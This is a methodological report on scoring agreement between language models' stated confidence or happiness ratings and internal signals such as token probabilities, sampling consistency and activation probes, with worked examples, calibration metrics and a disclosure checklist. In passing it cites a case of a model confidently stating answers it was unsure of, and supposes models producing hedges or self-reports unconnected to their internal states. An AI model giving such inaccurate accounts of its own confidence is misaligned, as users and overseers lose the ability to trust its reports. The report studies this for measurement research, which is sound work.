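# Measuring agreement between a model's internal and stated states when there is no ground truth

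## Two signals and no answer key

People often ask large language models about themselves, such as how sure they are of an answer or how they feel. The reply gives one reading of the model's state. Researchers can take another from the model's internal computations, or from how its answers vary when they ask it the same question many times. The two readings can agree and both be wrong, but people may be inclined to trust them when they agree, especially if there is nothing better to check them against. Often there isn't, since a company may have no record of which of its model's answers were right, and no record exists of how happy a model is.

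The *stated signal* is the model's description of its own state, given as a number, a yes or no, or a hedge such as "I think". The *internal signal* is researchers' estimate of that state from the model's token probabilities, repeated answers or activations. The *target state* is what both signals are meant to measure, and nobody observes it directly. A *label* is an independent record of the truth, such as a grader's mark that an answer is correct.

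### How sure is the model?

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and for the probability that its answer is right. The model replies "Canberra" and ".9". The .9 is its *verbalized confidence*, which is the stated signal here.

The internal signal comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At the start of an answer, the model might give Canberra .7 and Sydney .2, and spread the remaining .1 over thousands of other tokens. The .7 is a *token confidence*. Longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of their tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so an answer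 of two tokens with probabilities .9 and .4 scores the square root of .36, or .6.

A model samples its answers at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs, and this variation is informative. If seven answers out of ten name Canberra, that answer has a *sampling consistency* of .7. Free-form answers are harder to count because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw five responses per question and use a separate language model to group those that share a meaning. They treat all such internal readings as a second signal, not as the truth about the model's uncertainty. Token probabilities are often miscalibrated, so answers with a probability of .7 may be right much more or much less than 70% of the time.

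Papers differ on what these numbers should measure. Kim and Kang take a confidence score to mean how likely the answer is to be correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the model's intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Sampling consistency measures this uncertainty almost directly, but a model can repeat a falsehood with perfect consistency. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adds a third candidate, the model's commitment to its answer. In four models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, verbalized confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Anyone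 who scores agreement therefore has to specify the target first. In this report, the target for confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, except where a source uses a different one.

### How happy is the model?

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) held ten-turn conversations with eight models and asked each one at every turn to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". This rating is the stated signal.

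Token probabilities are of little use as the internal signal here because they duplicate the stated signal. The probability that a model gives to the digit 7 only measures how likely it is to answer 7. Martorell and Bianchi compute the stated rating from these probabilities, as an average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. Repeated sampling has the same defect, because it shows how stable the rating is but not what it reflects. The internal signal has to come from an earlier stage of the model's computation than the token probabilities.

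A model turns text into probabilities by passing long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a stack of layers. A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers fit to read one concept from the activations. To build a probe for happiness, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two instructions, one to be happy and one to be sad. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. After some rescaling, the difference is a direction *v* in the space of activations. The probe score at any later token is the dot product *h* · *v*, where *h* is the list of activations at that token. A high score means the activations resemble those behind the happy answers.

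The labels in that procedure record which instruction the model was given, not what state it was in. The probes do pick up something real, because when the researchers added the direction to a model's activations while it wrote, a judge model could usually tell which of two responses was happier. But Martorell and Bianchi concede that their probes may measure something closer to expressed affect than to a state independent of the conversation.

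AI companies already collect both signals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes interviews in which the model rated its sentiment about its own circumstances on a 7-point scale. Anthropic compared the ratings with probes for 57 emotion concepts and found that the strongest correlations were .3 to .4 in magnitude. The company warns that these probes also respond to surface wording. We can't tell from a correlation of .4 alone whether the probe is good and the report poor, the report is good and the probe poor, or both are mediocre and react to the same cheerful phrases.

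### Uncollected, contested and impossible labels

Sometimes labels exist but nobody has collected them. For example, when a model names the American station that first aired a Canadian reality series, the right answer is on record somewhere. Collecting labels takes time and money, so it usually makes sense to check a sample by hand. Zhang and colleagues advise such a check for models whose internal signals are inaccessible. They recommend testing the model's stated confidence on held-out examples before using it to control any decision.

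In other cases labels exist but graders disagree about them, even in trivia. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "Canberra, Australia", the answer is wrong under a rule that requires an exact match but right under a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference. Kim and Kang found that such measurement choices affect how verbalized confidence compares with token confidence, and in some settings change which one looks better. Adding labels does not solve this problem, but it helps to score the signals under each defensible rule and check whether the conclusion holds.

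No one has independent access to an affective state, so there is no ground truth to collect or dispute. Research on people has a similar problem. According to *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, neither bodily measurements nor facial expressions are suitable for inferring what someone feels, and self-report remains the most direct measure. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* offers an explanation from one theory of emotion, which holds that bodily responses vary widely within the same emotional category and can be similar across very different emotions.

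When a person reports sadness, we have some reason to presume that the report comes from sadness. But a language model could write a convincing report of feeling just because it has learned from a vast number of human ones. Training can also push the reports in a particular direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a mean self-rating of 4.41 out of 7, slightly above neutral. In 93.9% of responses, the model added that it might be answering positively only because it was trained to. That caveat is also a stated signal, and Anthropic suspects that it comes from discussion of the problem in the training data rather than from advanced self-awareness.

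Confidence can be only partly checked against ground truth. A label records whether an answer was right, not how likely it was to be right, so only accuracy over many answers can show whether a confidence of .7 was justified. If the target is how settled the model is on its answer, correctness does not measure it.

### Matching, accuracy and origin

People look to agreement scores to settle three different things:

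- *Matching*: does the report match the internal signal?
- *Accuracy*: do both signals match the target state?
- *Origin*: did the model produce the report from the internal state, or from something else?

An agreement score directly measures only matching. You can't infer the other two from a high score or rule them out from a low one.

If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of .95 and says that it is 95% sure, its report still matches its internal signal perfectly. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes". They still recommend that developers aim for *faithful calibration*, though they use a slightly different name for it. It means that expressed confidence matches internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. They recommend it because the model already contains everything needed to achieve it, whereas accuracy also depends on facts the model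 may never have learned. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) describes a way to train a model until its verbalized confidence matches its token confidence. The paper reports mixed effects on how often the answers were correct, and notes that the method helps most when token confidence is the better calibrated of the two. When it isn't, the training would teach the model to faithfully report a poorly calibrated number.

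If the two signals differ, at least one of them is not exactly right, whereas a match doesn't show that either is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

A match between a model's stated and internal confidence also does not show that the internal state produced the statement. Yona and colleagues worry about a model that learns to hedge whenever a question names an obscure person or place. Token confidence also tends to be low on obscure subjects, so the hedges would match the internal signal quite well even though the internal state played no part in producing them.

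Similarly, a model's stated confidence can be accurate without coming from its internal state. Suppose its training text included published test results for similar models, with high marks in geography and low marks in chemistry. The model could state a suitable confidence for each subject by repeating what it had read. Accuracy comes close to implying that the internal and stated signals match, because two signals that equalled the target exactly would equal each other. But real signals are imperfect. When two of them follow the target loosely, with unrelated errors, they follow each other even more loosely, so two useful signals can have a low agreement score.

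The happiness ratings seem to originate in the models' internal states but match them only weakly. Martorell and Bianchi tested *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change an internal state. Steering happiness and three other states moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models seem to use these directions to produce the rating. Yet the happiness rating hardly followed the probe score from before the question. Even where the two had a reliable positive association, the probe score accounted for about 2% of the variation in the rating.

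Tracing a report to its origin can also lead to an internal state other than the one the report is supposed to describe. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that an internal state that helps produce the model's verbalized confidence already encoded whether the model would later abstain, before it was offered the option. That state looks more like readiness to commit than an estimate of being right.

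Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Its fluent account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They judge the account an imitation of how human writers talk. In another case, Gemini correctly estimated that its temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, was low. This meets their definition because the setting had shaped the text and the model inferred the setting from the text, although any reader could have inspected the same text.

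### Notation and a worked example

Two equations keep the sources of agreement apart:

S = T + C + e₁

I = T + C + e₂

S is the stated signal, I the internal signal and T the target state, all on a common scale. C is the *shared error*, which moves both signals the same way. The terms e₁ and e₂ are *independent noise*, error in each signal that is unrelated to error in the other. The standard theory of psychological tests treats an observed score as a true score plus error. It assumes that errors on different measures are uncorrelated, whereas including C allows the errors in S and I to be correlated.

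Two thermometers in the same sunny window have a large C, so they agree closely and both read too high. The same may be true of a task in Zhang and colleagues that asks models to pick out humorous misspellings of names. The models did rather badly, yet their verbalized and token confidence rose and fell together more than results on other tasks of similar difficulty would suggest. The researchers guess that confidence followed how familiar the spelling looked. That familiarity would be part of C, which cancels when one signal is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them cannot be used to detect it.

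The equations are a simplification. Probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1, and a 0–9 rating and a probe score must be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. If a model has a fixed tendency to overstate confidence that affects only the stated signal, that bias is included in e₁, so e₁ need not average out to zero. The equations also don't represent where the report comes from. The same values of S and I could arise whether the model drew its report from the state or from the wording of the question.

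The following invented data give confidence for a model's answers to eight questions, and serve as the common example for the scores.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence (I) | .2 | .3 | .4 | .5 | .6 | .7 | .8 | .9 |
| Stated confidence (S) | .7 | .8 | .7 | .8 | .9 | .8 | .9 | .9 |

The internal values spread evenly from .2 to .9, while the stated values never drop below .7. Real models often bunch their stated confidence more tightly than this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time. Nobody has graded the eight answers, so the table has no row for correctness.

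## How each signal is read, and how much the reading method matters

The eight-question table gives one stated and one internal value for each answer. Each value comes from a procedure, and another reasonable procedure could give a different number for the same answer. An agreement score therefore depends on the procedures chosen to read both signals.

### Reading the stated signal

The simplest way to get verbalized confidence is to ask for an answer and a probability in one message. Kim and Kang ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, and tell the model to label the two parts. A program then uses the labels to extract the answer and the confidence. Other researchers let the model answer first and ask for the probability in a follow-up message, as in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026).

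Some replies contain no usable number, and Kim and Kang drop these. In their worst case, one model on one dataset, they lost about 10% of the replies, often because a long answer used up the 32-token limit before the model reached the probability. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tried three prompt templates on SmolVLM, a small model that answers questions about images. The best template produced a readable confidence for one trial item out of five. An agreement score computed on the usable replies covers only questions where the model followed the format, which may not be typical.

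The response scale also affects the confidence a model states. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those. With a scale from 0 to 20, confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat better in every model. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models still clustered near the top. Dai and Wang convert replies to the range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest allowed value and dividing by the width of the scale. A reply of 90 becomes .9 on the 0–100 scale but .75 on the 60–100 scale, so a model that writes 90 by default on both would appear less confident on the second.

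Researchers with access to token probabilities can recover some of the detail that this bunching hides. For a one-digit rating, sampling draws a digit at random according to the model's probabilities, while *greedy decoding* always takes the most probable digit. Martorell and Bianchi use the *expected value* as their rating, which is the average of all ten digits weighted by their probabilities.

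Suppose a model gives the digits 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of .1, .5 and .4 at one point in a conversation, and .4, .5 and .1 later. Greedy decoding returns 7 both times, but the expected value falls from 7.3 to 6.7.

Martorell and Bianchi compared these methods on 32,000 ratings of happiness and three other states. They measured the spread of the ratings in bits of entropy, where ten equally common values would give 3.32 bits. Greedy ratings had only 0.53 to 1.06 bits across the four states, and expected values had 0.85 to 1.54. Sampled digits were about as spread out as expected values, but some of their spread comes from the random draw. The expected value also carried more information about the probed state. The choice of method can therefore change an agreement score even when the model and its output probabilities stay the same.

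Confidence out of 100 usually takes two digits, which complicates the calculation. If a model writes 95, the software gets the probabilities of every possible first digit, but it gets the probabilities of the second digit only for a first digit of 9. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) treats the two digits as independent, on the grounds that the first contributes most of the value.

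Users never see the expected value, though. They see the number the model wrote, so researchers should score that number to find out whether users can rely on it.

### Reading the internal signal

To read token confidence, researchers place the answer after some text and have the model compute the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The model writes nothing new in this step. A rule then turns the token probabilities into one number. For the two-token answer with probabilities .9 and .4, common rules give quite different results:

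| Rule | Token confidence |
|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | .36 |
| Geometric mean | .60 |
| Arithmetic mean | .65 |
| First token only | .90 |

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. The geometric mean corrects for this by taking the *n*th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens. Ferdous uses the arithmetic mean. The first-token rule ignores everything after the first token, so it can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" if both begin with the token "New". In multiple-choice tasks, Zhang and colleagues look only at the tokens for the available options and rescale their probabilities to sum to one.

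Another method shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses this ratio as a token-based confidence score. The ratio is arguably closer to a stated signal, since it measures how likely the model is to reply "True" when asked about its own answer.

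Trying more ways of summarizing token probabilities may not bring them much closer to stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarized each answer's token probabilities in six ways, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. Random variation in stated confidence can't fully account for this low figure, because two ratings of the same answers correlated at .63.

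Token confidence is harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning often contains the answer, so the model only has to repeat it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which models that answer questions about images had to reason and answer again with their earlier attempts still in context. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore computes confidence from the reasoning tokens and leaves out the final answer tokens.

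In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared answers given with and without reasoning by a model trained to forecast news events. Reasoning concentrated probability on the leading answer for about two-thirds of the questions, but the model's stated confidence hardly changed. The measured agreement between stated confidence and token probabilities could therefore depend on whether the probabilities were read before or after the reasoning.

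Sampling consistency avoids this problem if the model reasons afresh for every sample. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) computes it for the most common answer. Long responses make many claims, possibly in different orders, so *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) draws 20 further responses and has a judge model check each claim against all of them. A response that doesn't address the claim counts as halfway between agreement and contradiction.

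The number of samples limits how precisely researchers can estimate how often a model gives an answer. If a model would give an answer 70% of the time, the share of ten samples with that answer has a standard error of about .14, which is large compared with the differences researchers often want to detect.

Sampling temperature also affects how consistent a model's answers are. Sarfati and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the average share of the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the average stated confidence stayed near 50%. The model therefore looks underconfident relative to its own consistency at low temperatures and overconfident at high ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) studies models that describe the activations of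 other models, and chooses the temperature at which average consistency matches accuracy on a few labeled examples. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across models. When no labels are available, the paper recommends the default of 1.0. The level of sampling consistency therefore depends partly on a conventional choice of temperature.

### Both signals must describe the same answer

Kim and Kang's *alignment rule* requires the verbalized confidence, the token confidence and any correctness label to refer to the same model answer to the same question. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" and says that it is 90% sure. Comparing this 0.9 with the token probability of "Canberra", the answer in the dataset, would break the rule because the two numbers measure confidence in different answers.

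Kim and Kang used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure the effect of this mistake. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of .9 and .6, and two wrong ones have .7 and .3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four correct–wrong pairs, so AUROC is .75. A value of .5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

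Under the prompt that had produced the answers, replacing each model's answer with the reference answer lowered average token confidence from .732 to .273 but raised AUROC slightly, from .757 to .783. Confidence in the reference answer averaged .460 when the model had answered correctly and .105 when it had not, a wider gap than the .833 and .658 for the model's own answers. This is expected, because a model that can answer correctly tends to give the correct answer a high probability. Scoring the reference answer therefore adds information about the correct answer to the internal signal, which makes the signal look better than it is.

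This mistake requires reference answers, but researchers can make similar ones without them. For example, they might take stated confidence from one sampled answer and sampling consistency from the most common answer, which may be different. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this by averaging stated confidence only over the samples that give the most common answer. For free-text tasks, Zhang and colleagues use *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely probability is spread across groups of answers that share a meaning. It describes the whole question rather than any one answer, so they compare it with stated confidence averaged over all the samples.

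Internal and stated confidence in an answer should be measured on the same string of text, because rewording a correct answer can change the stated confidence. Kim and Kang gave models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms and asked for the probability that each was right. On average, stated confidence was .114 higher for the dataset's main form than for the first alternative it listed.

### The same answers after different prompts

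Even when both signals describe the same string, token confidence depends on the text before that string. Kim and Kang isolated this effect by testing five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model first answered under the prompt that asks for a guess and a probability. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and measured the answer's token confidence with different text before it. Under the *original prompt*, the answer follows the instructions that produced it, while under the *bare prompt* it follows only the question and the word "Answer:".

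The gap between the two signals in each setting was the score of verbalized confidence minus the score of token confidence. It was computed for both AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy.

| Over the 20 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap under the bare prompt | .304 | .145 |
| Average change in the gap from bare to original prompt | .287 | .189 |
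| Settings where the 95% interval of the change excludes zero | 19 | 17 |
| Settings where the better signal clearly flipped | 8 | 8 |

Changing the prompt shifted the gap between token and verbalized confidence by about as much as the gap itself. Token AUROC averaged .568 under the bare prompt and .757 under the original one, and it was higher under the original in all 20 settings. Verbalized AUROC was .702 under both because neither the statements nor the labels had changed. On average, verbalized confidence therefore predicted correctness better than token confidence under the bare prompt, but worse under the original.

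Some of the increase in token confidence comes from greedy decoding, which builds each answer from the tokens that are most probable under the original prompt. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the same models gave when asked only for a short guess. The first set scored .187 higher than the second under the original prompt, but the two sets scored almost the same under the bare prompt.

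The wording of the instruction explains most of the change in AUROC. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. Replacing the plain question with a request for only a short guess changed verbalized confidence's AUROC lead over token confidence from .153 to −.019, and the full original prompt brought it to −.055. A plausible reason is that chat models often answer a plain question in a full sentence. The probability that the reply starts with the answer itself, such as "Canberra", would then reflect the model's style as well as its knowledge.

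The main result is somewhat less alarming when the baseline is the request for a short guess. With that baseline, Kim and Kang found that the gap changed by only .113 in ECE and .050 in AUROC, and which signal was better no longer clearly changed in any setting. In a multiple-choice version, where every prompt asked for a letter, the average change in AUROC was .043. Asking for a confidence seems to matter less than asking for a short answer. Zhang and colleagues removed the confidence request from their classification prompts and found no significant change in the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models, though those of base models shifted slightly.

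Larger models also seem to be affected. In four models with up to 72 billion parameters, the change was at least as large as in the main experiment. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before they answer.

### What carries over when there are no labels

AUROC and ECE both need labels, but part of the result doesn't depend on them. AUROC depends only on which answers are correct and how all the answers are ranked by score. Kim and Kang kept the correct answers fixed, so AUROC could change only if the order of the token scores changed. Reordering one signal's scores while the other signal stays fixed can also change the rank agreement between them.

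In the eight-question example, suppose a new prompt raised the internal confidence for question 1 from .2 to .95 and changed nothing else. Question 1 would go from the lowest internal value to the highest, while its stated confidence of .7 would still tie for the lowest. Agreement would drop even though the model's answers and statements stayed the same. Kim and Kang do not report how much the correlation between their two signals changed, and it could have risen or fallen.

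Average token confidence was .149 under the bare prompt and .732 under the original one. Because stated confidence was fixed, the average difference between the two signals changed by .583. The models' average stated confidence was roughly .8 to .9, so it exceeded token confidence by about .7 under the bare prompt and about .1 under the original one.

Zhang and colleagues show that an agreement score can change with the prompt. In three models, putting praise such as "You are a genius" before the task raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10, and the correlation between stated confidence and token confidence fell from .266 to .130. Irrelevant sentences also lowered the correlation, to .178. Asking the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities had no significant effect.

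An agreement score depends on the protocol as well as the model. Using the same protocol for every model only partly solves this problem, because the same change to the prompt can affect models differently. In Kim and Kang's tests, asking for a short guess raised token AUROC by .225 in Qwen2.5-7B but by only .060 in Mistral-7B. A ranking of models by agreement might therefore change with the prompt, even if every model gets the same one.

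### What to disclose

Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies that compare a stated signal with a probability-based one, covering 15 methods. For 11 of the methods, the study specified both the text before the answer and the point where the answer began. Nine methods read the internal signal under a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and the other six used a prompt that did. The review was not a representative survey, but it shows that published results can come from quite different measurements.

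The following list adapts their reporting checklist to agreement scores without labels, and adds items for missing replies, sampling consistency and probes.

| Part of the measurement | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Answer | The full prompt and decoding settings, and whether the model wrote the answer or received it |
| Stated signal | The exact question and scale, whether the model answered first, and whether the value is sampled, greedy or expected |
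| Missing replies | The rule for extracting the number, and the share of replies dropped |
| Token confidence | All text before the answer, including the markers that separate user and model, and the rule for combining tokens |
| Sampling consistency | The number of samples, the temperature, and the method for grouping answers |
| Probe score | The training texts, the layer, and the tokens at which the researchers read the score |
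| Alignment | The exact answer that each signal describes |
| Agreement score | The formula, and an interval that shows its uncertainty |

When labels exist, Kim and Kang also ask for the correctness rule, the method used to estimate ECE, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE.

They argue that no prompt gives a neutral reading of token confidence, so the choice should follow the intended use. If a system will use confidence to decide whether to show its own answer, researchers should read it under the prompt that produced the answer. If there is no single intended use, researchers can reasonably compute agreement under several defensible protocols and report the range. Kim and Kang did this for their own comparison, with three positions for the answer and two ways of combining token probabilities. In 17 of the 20 settings, which signal had the higher AUROC depended on which of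 the six resulting protocols was used.

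## Scoring the gap: calibration-type measures

The simplest agreement score is the average difference between stated and internal confidence. In the eight-question example, stated confidence exceeds internal confidence by .5, .5, .3, .3, .3, .1, .1 and 0, an average of .2625. Most published scores are variations on this average. They differ in whether positive and negative gaps can offset each other and in how much each answer counts, and these choices can change which model scores better.

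### Calibration error with and without labels

Since one answer can't show whether a confidence was justified, expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin, and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to ten answers and gets seven right, and assigns 60% confidence to ten others and gets six right. The two bins have gaps of .2 and 0, so ECE is .1.

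Without labels, researchers can replace accuracy with average internal confidence in a calibration measure. A score of 0 then means, for example, that the model's internal confidence averages 80% wherever it says it is 80% sure, but the answers could all still be wrong.

The substitution also removes the main reason for using bins. Internal confidence is a graded number for each answer rather than a right-or-wrong label, so researchers can compare it with stated confidence one answer at a time. Bins still help average out noise in the internal signal, but they discard information about individual answers.

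For example, if the model had stated .55 for all eight questions, the binned gap would be 0, because internal confidence also averages .55. Yona and colleagues describe the same weakness in ordinary calibration. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Comparing one answer at a time doesn't fully solve this problem. A constant stated confidence of .55 has an average absolute gap of .20, smaller than the original statements' .2625, even though only the original statements tend to rise with internal confidence.

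### Bins, kernels and cancellation

*Equal-width* bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to .1 and .1 to .2. Some may hold hundreds of answers and others none. *Equal-mass* bins hold the same number of answers each, so their averages are about equally reliable, but they can be very wide where answers are scarce. They also work poorly for stated confidence, because models reuse the same few numbers. If 60% of the replies are exactly 95, equal-mass bins split identical replies arbitrarily.

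ECE weights each bin by its number of answers, so the most common confidence levels dominate the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two variants. Static calibration error (SCE) gives every equal-width bin the same weight, so bins with few answers count as much as bins with many. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) also weights bins equally, but each bin holds the same number of answers, so common confidence levels still count most.

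Bin edges can also change the score. Suppose two answers have stated confidences of .49 and .51 and internal confidences of .30 and .70. If an edge falls at .5, each answer has its own bin and the score is .19. If one bin runs from .4 to .6, the gaps cancel and the score is 0.

Kernel versions replace the bins with a moving average. At each level of stated confidence, they average the signed gaps of all the answers, giving the most weight to answers with similar stated confidence. They then average the absolute values of the results. SmoothECE, which Yona and colleagues use to measure calibration in a simulation, is one such measure. Small changes in confidence no longer cause jumps in the score, but researchers still have to choose how wide to make the moving average. If it covers the whole scale, the score approaches the difference between average internal confidence and average stated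 confidence.

Grouping answers into bins can hide serious mismatches because positive and negative gaps cancel when averaged. Suppose a model has internal confidence .5 in each of two answers but states .2 for one and .8 for the other. If researchers group answers by internal confidence, both fall in the same bin, where stated confidence averages .5 and the gap is 0, even though the average absolute gap across the two answers is .3. Grouping by stated confidence would reveal this mismatch but hide the reverse case, in which the model states .5 for both answers and its internal confidence is .2 in one and .8 in the other.

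### Which signal to group by

Grouping by the stated signal shows what internal confidence to expect when the model's stated confidence is 80%, while grouping by the internal signal shows what stated confidence to expect when its internal confidence is 80%. If both signals are noisy, the two results can seem to contradict each other.

Suppose the target state is .4 for half of the answers and .6 for the other half. The internal signal and the stated confidence are each .1 too high or .1 too low, at random and independently. A stated confidence of .7 occurs only when the target is .6 and the stated error is positive. For those answers, the internal signal is equally likely to be .5 or .7, so it averages .6 and the model looks overconfident by .1.

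By the same reasoning, when internal confidence is .7, stated confidence averages .6, so the model looks underconfident by .1. The two signals have the same overall average and the same amount of noise. The apparent bias arises because selecting extreme values of a noisy signal also selects errors in that direction.

If the stated signal is exact and only the internal one is noisy, grouping by the stated signal gives the correct gap of 0. Grouping by the internal signal gives .05, because a quarter of the answers have an internal reading of .7 but a stated confidence of .6, and another quarter have an internal reading of .3 but a stated confidence of .4. So grouping by a noisy signal can make a faithful model look slightly unfaithful, no matter how many answers researchers collect.

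*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* groups sentences by the stated signal, a hedge such as "I think", and averages the model's internal confidence over each group. This allows a model to use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it does so consistently. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the averages for different hedges were close together, so a reader would learn little about a model's confidence from its choice of hedge.

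### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a score for ordinary prose, where the model hedges in words. A judge model splits a response into assertions and rates how decisive each one sounds from 0 to 1. In the judge instructions of a later study, "probably" in one example sentence rates .689. The internal signal is the assertion's sampling consistency. The *faithfulness score* of a response is:

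F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The average runs over the assertions in the response. F is 1 if every assertion sounds exactly as confident as the model is internally. The formula also works for numerical confidence, and the eight-question example scores 1 − .2625, or .7375. The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so overstatement on one answer can't offset understatement on another.

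A simple average of F over a dataset depends heavily on how confident the model is. If a model always sounds certain, its average F equals its average internal confidence. On a dataset of easy questions, that average could be .95 even if the model never hedges when it should.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore proposed conditional mean faithful generation (*cMFG*). It sorts responses into ten equal-width bins by internal confidence, averages F within each bin, then averages the ten means equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about .05 in the lowest bin, .95 in the highest, and .5 overall.

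The ten bins cover the whole scale, even if the model uses only part of it. Suppose a model is perfectly faithful and its internal confidence always lies between .6 and 1. Four bins score 1 and six are empty. If researchers fill the empty bins with .5, the model's score is (4 × 1 + 6 × .5) / 10, or .70. In the eight-question example, two bins are empty, and filling them with .5 would lower the score from .7375 to .69.

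Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use a revised score, *cMFG\**, to fix this. It uses equal-mass bins, so none is empty, and weights each bin by its width on the internal confidence scale, so crowded regions don't count more. It covers only the range between the model's lowest and highest internal confidence.

With four bins of two answers each, the example works out as follows. The boundaries lie midway between neighboring bins.

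| Internal confidence in the bin | Interval | Width | Average F |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2, .3 | .20 to .35 | .15 | .50 |
| .4, .5 | .35 to .55 | .20 | .70 |
| .6, .7 | .55 to .75 | .20 | .80 |
| .8, .9 | .75 to .90 | .15 | .95 |

The weighted average is .739, almost the same as the simple average because the internal values are evenly spaced.

### What a score of .5 means

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues say that a model scores .5 when its stated confidence is random or constant and unrelated to its internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score .5, but some other constant levels of confidence give different scores. The table gives the expected scores for several ways of ignoring internal confidence, with all levels of internal confidence in the range weighted equally.

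| Stated confidence | Internal range 0 to 1 | Internal range .6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | .50 | .80 |
| 0 or 1 at random | .50 | .50 |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | .67 | .65 |
| Always .5 | .75 | .70 |
| Always .8 | .66 | .90 |

A model could get .75 on cMFG by saying "50%" every time. With cMFG\*, the baseline score from a constant answer also depends on the range of the model's internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets .5 if its internal confidence spans the whole scale and .8 if it stays above .6. Two models with equal scores may therefore beat their baselines by different amounts. It would help if papers also reported the best score a constant answer could get, which researchers can compute from the internal values alone.

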